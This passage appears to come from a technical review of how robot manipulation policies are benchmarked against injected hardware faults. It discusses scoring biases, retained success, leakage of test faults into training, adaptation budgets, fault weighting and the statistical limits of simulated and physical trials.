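SmolVLA lost the fewest points of all fourteen policies but the largest share of its successes. Counting points lost favours weak policies because their scores have less room to fall. SmolVLA could lose at most 26.1 points, and in one group of tasks it succeeded in only 0.4 percent of undisturbed runs, so a change could hardly lower its score there.

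The share of successes lost has the opposite bias. If success were pure luck and the change were harmless, a policy with a success rate of $p$ would still fail to repeat a share $1 - p$ of its successes. SmolVLA would appear to lose 73.9 percent of its successes and MolmoAct2 19.7 percent. Real outcomes depend less on luck, because some cases are much easier than others and the paired runs share their early actions, but chance is still likely to inflate this measure more for a weaker policy.

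The last row of the table avoids this problem by comparing the two success rates directly:

$$1 - \frac{S_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{without}}} = 1 - \frac{15.0}{26.1} \approx 42 \text{ percent}.$$

If the change is harmless, chance gains and losses cancel out on average, and the result is close to zero. SmolVLA still does much worse than MolmoAct2 on this measure, so chance alone does not explain its fragility. The ratio becomes unreliable when the success rate without the change is close to zero, because a few lucky runs can then double it. The second row matters most for choosing which policy to deploy, and MolmoAct2 is far ahead there.

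A low score can also result from the tester's mistake. In an early run with no hardware faults, Cui and colleagues found that X-VLA succeeded in only 26, 1, 57 and 3 percent of episodes on the four sets of tasks, because they had converted its target poses into shifts and made it replan too often. With the format its developers intended, it succeeded in 97.6 percent. They found the error by comparing each model's success rate without faults to its published score, which took about 400 episodes for most models. A few gaps remained unexplained, such as NORA's score of 83.8 percent against a published 87.9.

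### Scoring only the cases a policy has solved

Many studies test a fault only in cases that the policy solved with intact hardware, so that they do not blame the fault for failures that would have happened without it. But this means that each policy is tested on a different set of cases.

A test might have ten easy scenes and ten hard ones. Policy A solves only the easy scenes, while policy B solves all twenty. After a camera fails, both still solve eight of the easy scenes, and B also solves two of the hard ones. Retained success is 80 percent (8/10) for A and 50 percent (10/20) for B, even though B solves every scene A solves, and more, both before and after the failure.

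MAIL-Bench tested each model's response to camera loss only on the scenes it had solved with intact cameras, which were 362 of 900 for π0.5 and 405 for GR00T N1.5. When the wrist view was lost at the earliest point, both models had the same average retained success, 16.5 percent, but π0.5 completed 73 scenes in total and GR00T completed 84. Training also changes which scenes are included. The MINT version of GR00T solved 490 scenes with intact cameras, so its retained success covers scenes on which the original GR00T was never tested with a fault.

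Some tasks have very few scenes left. With intact cameras, π0.5 closed the toaster oven door in only two of 50 scenes and opened the head of a stand mixer in 27. It scored 0.554 on both tasks, higher than on any other, and both count equally in the overall average.

One remedy is to compare policies only on scenes that all of them solved with the hardware intact. Every policy is then tested on the same scenes, but the set shrinks with each policy added, and the remaining scenes tend to be easy. A simpler safeguard is to report the number of successes out of all scenes alongside retained success. To count gains as well as losses, researchers would also have to run the fault in the unsolved scenes, which in MAIL-Bench would more than double the number of fault runs.

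### What the policy is told and what it has practised

The same success rate can be evidence of quite different abilities, depending on what information the controller had.

| What the controller has | Example | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the fault | The faults in LIBERO-RIG | Tolerance of the fault, or the ability to infer it |
| A flag for the failed part | The missing cameras in MAIL-Bench | Ability to work without a part once something has detected its failure |
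| A list of possible faults | Attri's nine command mappings | Ability to recognise a listed fault |
| Practice on the same kind of fault | MINT's training with missing views | A learned response to that fault |
| The exact fault | An oracle | Ability to compensate once the fault is identified |

Each of these tests is reasonable on its own, but it is unreasonable to mix them in one ranking. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends that researchers separately report any calibration or robot description available to a policy during testing, and that the input format distinguish a missing reading from an actual zero. If a policy depends on a flag, its test should include late flags and false alarms, because a real detector would produce both.

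A test of a policy that has practiced on a fault needs a matched control, like the one Jiang and colleagues trained for GR00T. Training that control took 12.9 hours on one graphics processor, much less than the 60 to 70 hours it took to test one version of a policy on the full benchmark. Jiang and colleagues also chose MINT's settings on scenes separate from the 900 test scenes.

Publishing a test makes it easier to practice on. Cui and colleagues released the settings of every fault, in files with 107,000 entries, so that other researchers can repeat the benchmark exactly, but a developer could also train on those faults. Lai and colleagues recommend checking whether test material could have leaked into training data, and they list replacing hidden tests as part of the work of maintaining a benchmark. A reasonable compromise is to publish one set of faults for development and keep a fresh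 set for the final comparison, behind a firewall like SAIL-ON's.

### Giving adaptation a budget

A policy that gets 500 new demonstrations on the altered robot should do better than one that gets 50. To compare methods fairly, *Physical AI* fixes the number of demonstrations, $N$, and the amount of further training. It defines the gain from earlier experience as

$$G(N) = \sum_{e,k} w_{e,k}\left[S^{\text{adapted}}_N(e,k) - S^{\text{baseline}}_N(e,k)\right].$$

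$S$ is the success rate on task $k$ with robot body $e$, and the weights $w_{e,k}$ add up to one. The baseline can be a policy with the same design and the same new data but no earlier training on other robots. As an invented example, suppose an arm gets a new gripper and 50 demonstrations with it. If the policy with earlier training then succeeds in 70 percent of trials and the baseline in 55 percent, the earlier training raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

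New skills may come at the expense of old ones, so the protocol also repeats the same tests on earlier robot bodies before and after the update. If there are $n$ such bodies, the average change is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_e \left[S_{\text{after}}(e) - S_{\text{before}}(e)\right].$$

If one old robot goes from 90 to 92 percent and another from 88 to 50, $R$ is −18 points, which does not show that the second robot has become nearly useless for some jobs. *Physical AI* therefore calls for separate results on each body and task, and for developers to decide before the update how much loss they will accept. Such a loss occurred in the touch experiment by Clark and colleagues, where a policy trained only on new recordings almost lost the ability to wipe a whiteboard.

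The protocol's third measure is the smallest tested number of demonstrations that reaches a chosen success rate. If the success rate is 20 percent with no demonstrations, 45 percent with ten, 82 percent with fifty and 78 percent with a hundred, the measure is fifty for a target of 80 percent. The full set of results is more informative because it shows that the success rate fell below the target again at a hundred. Test trials should come from different recording sessions than the training data, since near-copies of a demonstration would make the policy look more general than it is.

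This protocol suits planned changes, such as a new gripper. For a fault in the middle of a task, the budget is made up of time, test movements and failed attempts. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot spent its budget on trial gaits, and Attri's arm spent its budget on small test movements. If a method is allowed several attempts, the non-adaptive policy should get the same number. A policy that succeeds half the time by luck will succeed at least once in three tries with probability

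$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5 \text{ percent},$$

without learning anything.

Researchers should check old abilities when testing these methods too. In the tests by You and colleagues, for example, practice with weak motors made healthy robots walk less accurately. After a temporary fault, researchers should restore the hardware and test again to see whether the robot has kept a correction it no longer needs. For a fair test, they should also log both the command the policy proposed and the command that reached the motors, as *Physical AI* recommends. Otherwise, they may credit the policy with corrections made by the low-level controller.

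### Injected faults and real ones

A benchmark can be fair to every policy and still favour the wrong one if its faults differ from those a working robot meets. The size of each fault matters, for example. In LIBERO-MAX, moving the scene camera midway cut X-VLA's success rate from 68.2 to 12.4 percent. When Zhang and colleagues moved the camera only a quarter as far, X-VLA still succeeded 51.7 percent of the time. This suggests that X-VLA often copes with a light knock to the camera, although a reader who saw only the first result would conclude that it cannot cope with a knock at all.

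The mix of faults matters just as much. LIBERO-MAX and MAIL-Bench weight their different changes equally, which treats a rare fault as if it were as common as a frequent one. The averages from LIBERO-RIG show how this could affect a choice between two models:

| Fault | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 74.2% | 29.5% |
| Commands rotated | 75.1% | 96.8% |

If these were the only two faults and a share $f$ of them were rotated commands, X-VLA would do better when

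$$96.8f + 29.5(1 - f) > 75.1f + 74.2(1 - f),$$

which means $f$ above about 0.67. X-VLA is therefore the better choice only where calibration errors are more than twice as common as moved cameras. That may be true in a factory where the cameras are bolted to a steel frame, and false in a home where people bump into them. The benchmark cannot settle the question, because it needs counts of failures from robots in use.

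Faults also differ in how long they last. The scored camera losses in MAIL-Bench are permanent, but a loose cable can cut out a camera for half a second at a time. Jiang and colleagues include short dropouts, late images and recovering cameras in their software, but not in the official score. The simulated faults are also cleaner than many real ones would be. Suh and colleagues, for example, used perfectly black images.

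Maintenance logs could supply the missing counts if they recorded the right data. *Physical AI* recommends that working robots store the model version, the instruction, the state of the sensors, the commands, the outcome, and any anomaly or human intervention. A benchmark designer would also need the hours of operation, since ten camera failures in a hundred hours should carry far more weight than ten in a hundred thousand. The stage of the task and the duration of the fault would help to set realistic onsets. Logs are biased toward obvious faults, however. A dead camera is likely to produce a repair ticket, but a slightly rotated command frame may cause months of dropped parts before anyone identifies it. Occasional calibration checks on robots that seem to be working normally would reveal some of these faults.

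Until such records guide the choice of faults, it is safest to report results for each fault and severity separately, so that users can weight them to suit their own robots. This requires more runs, because each result needs enough cases to be reliable.

### Simulator drift, few tasks and few trials

Simulators do not always produce the same result when a test is repeated. When Cui and colleagues twisted the wrist camera, 30 of NORA's 2,000 episodes ended differently from the intact runs, even though NORA doesn't use that camera. LingBot-VA, which does not receive the arm's pose, scored 2.2 points higher when the reported pose was at its noisiest. Cui and colleagues have not found the cause, and they draw no conclusions from differences of that size. Every benchmark could measure this background noise by including a fault that cannot affect the policy. Researchers should also keep the simulator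 version the same and rerun some old results before starting new ones, as Cui and colleagues did.

A large number of episodes can give a false sense of precision. LIBERO-RIG has only 40 tasks, which is why its interval at the middle severity was about twelve times wider than 168,000 independent episodes would give. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent episodes, so the data were worth only about

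$$\frac{168{,}000}{12^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

independent episodes. Running each task more often would barely help. In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed tenth of the cases gave success rates and losses within 2.4 points of the full benchmark for all fourteen policies. New tasks would add more information than new episodes, but they need new solvability checks, and slow models make every addition expensive. LIBERO-RIG used about 54,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and one slow model, MolmoAct, accounted for nearly nine tenths of it.

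Small differences between individual policies are even less certain. Pakdamansavoji estimates that CALVIN-MAX had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between kinds of change when testing a single policy. Three otherwise identical copies of the MoDE policy, trained with different random seeds, gave results about 4 points apart. Most of these benchmarks test one trained copy of each policy, so a lead of a few points may come from the random seed rather than the method. Training several copies would show which, but it would multiply the part of the experiment that already uses the most resources.

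Physical trials are the scarcest evidence, and the studies described here typically run ten per condition. With ten trials of each policy, a difference of nine successes to four is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A team would need about 80 trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 80 and 60 percent. Starting both policies from the same positions makes each trial more informative. Alternating between the policies also helps, because a robot's motors warm up and its gripper wears during a long session, so the hardware would be in a slightly different condition for a policy tested entirely in the afternoon than for one tested in the morning.
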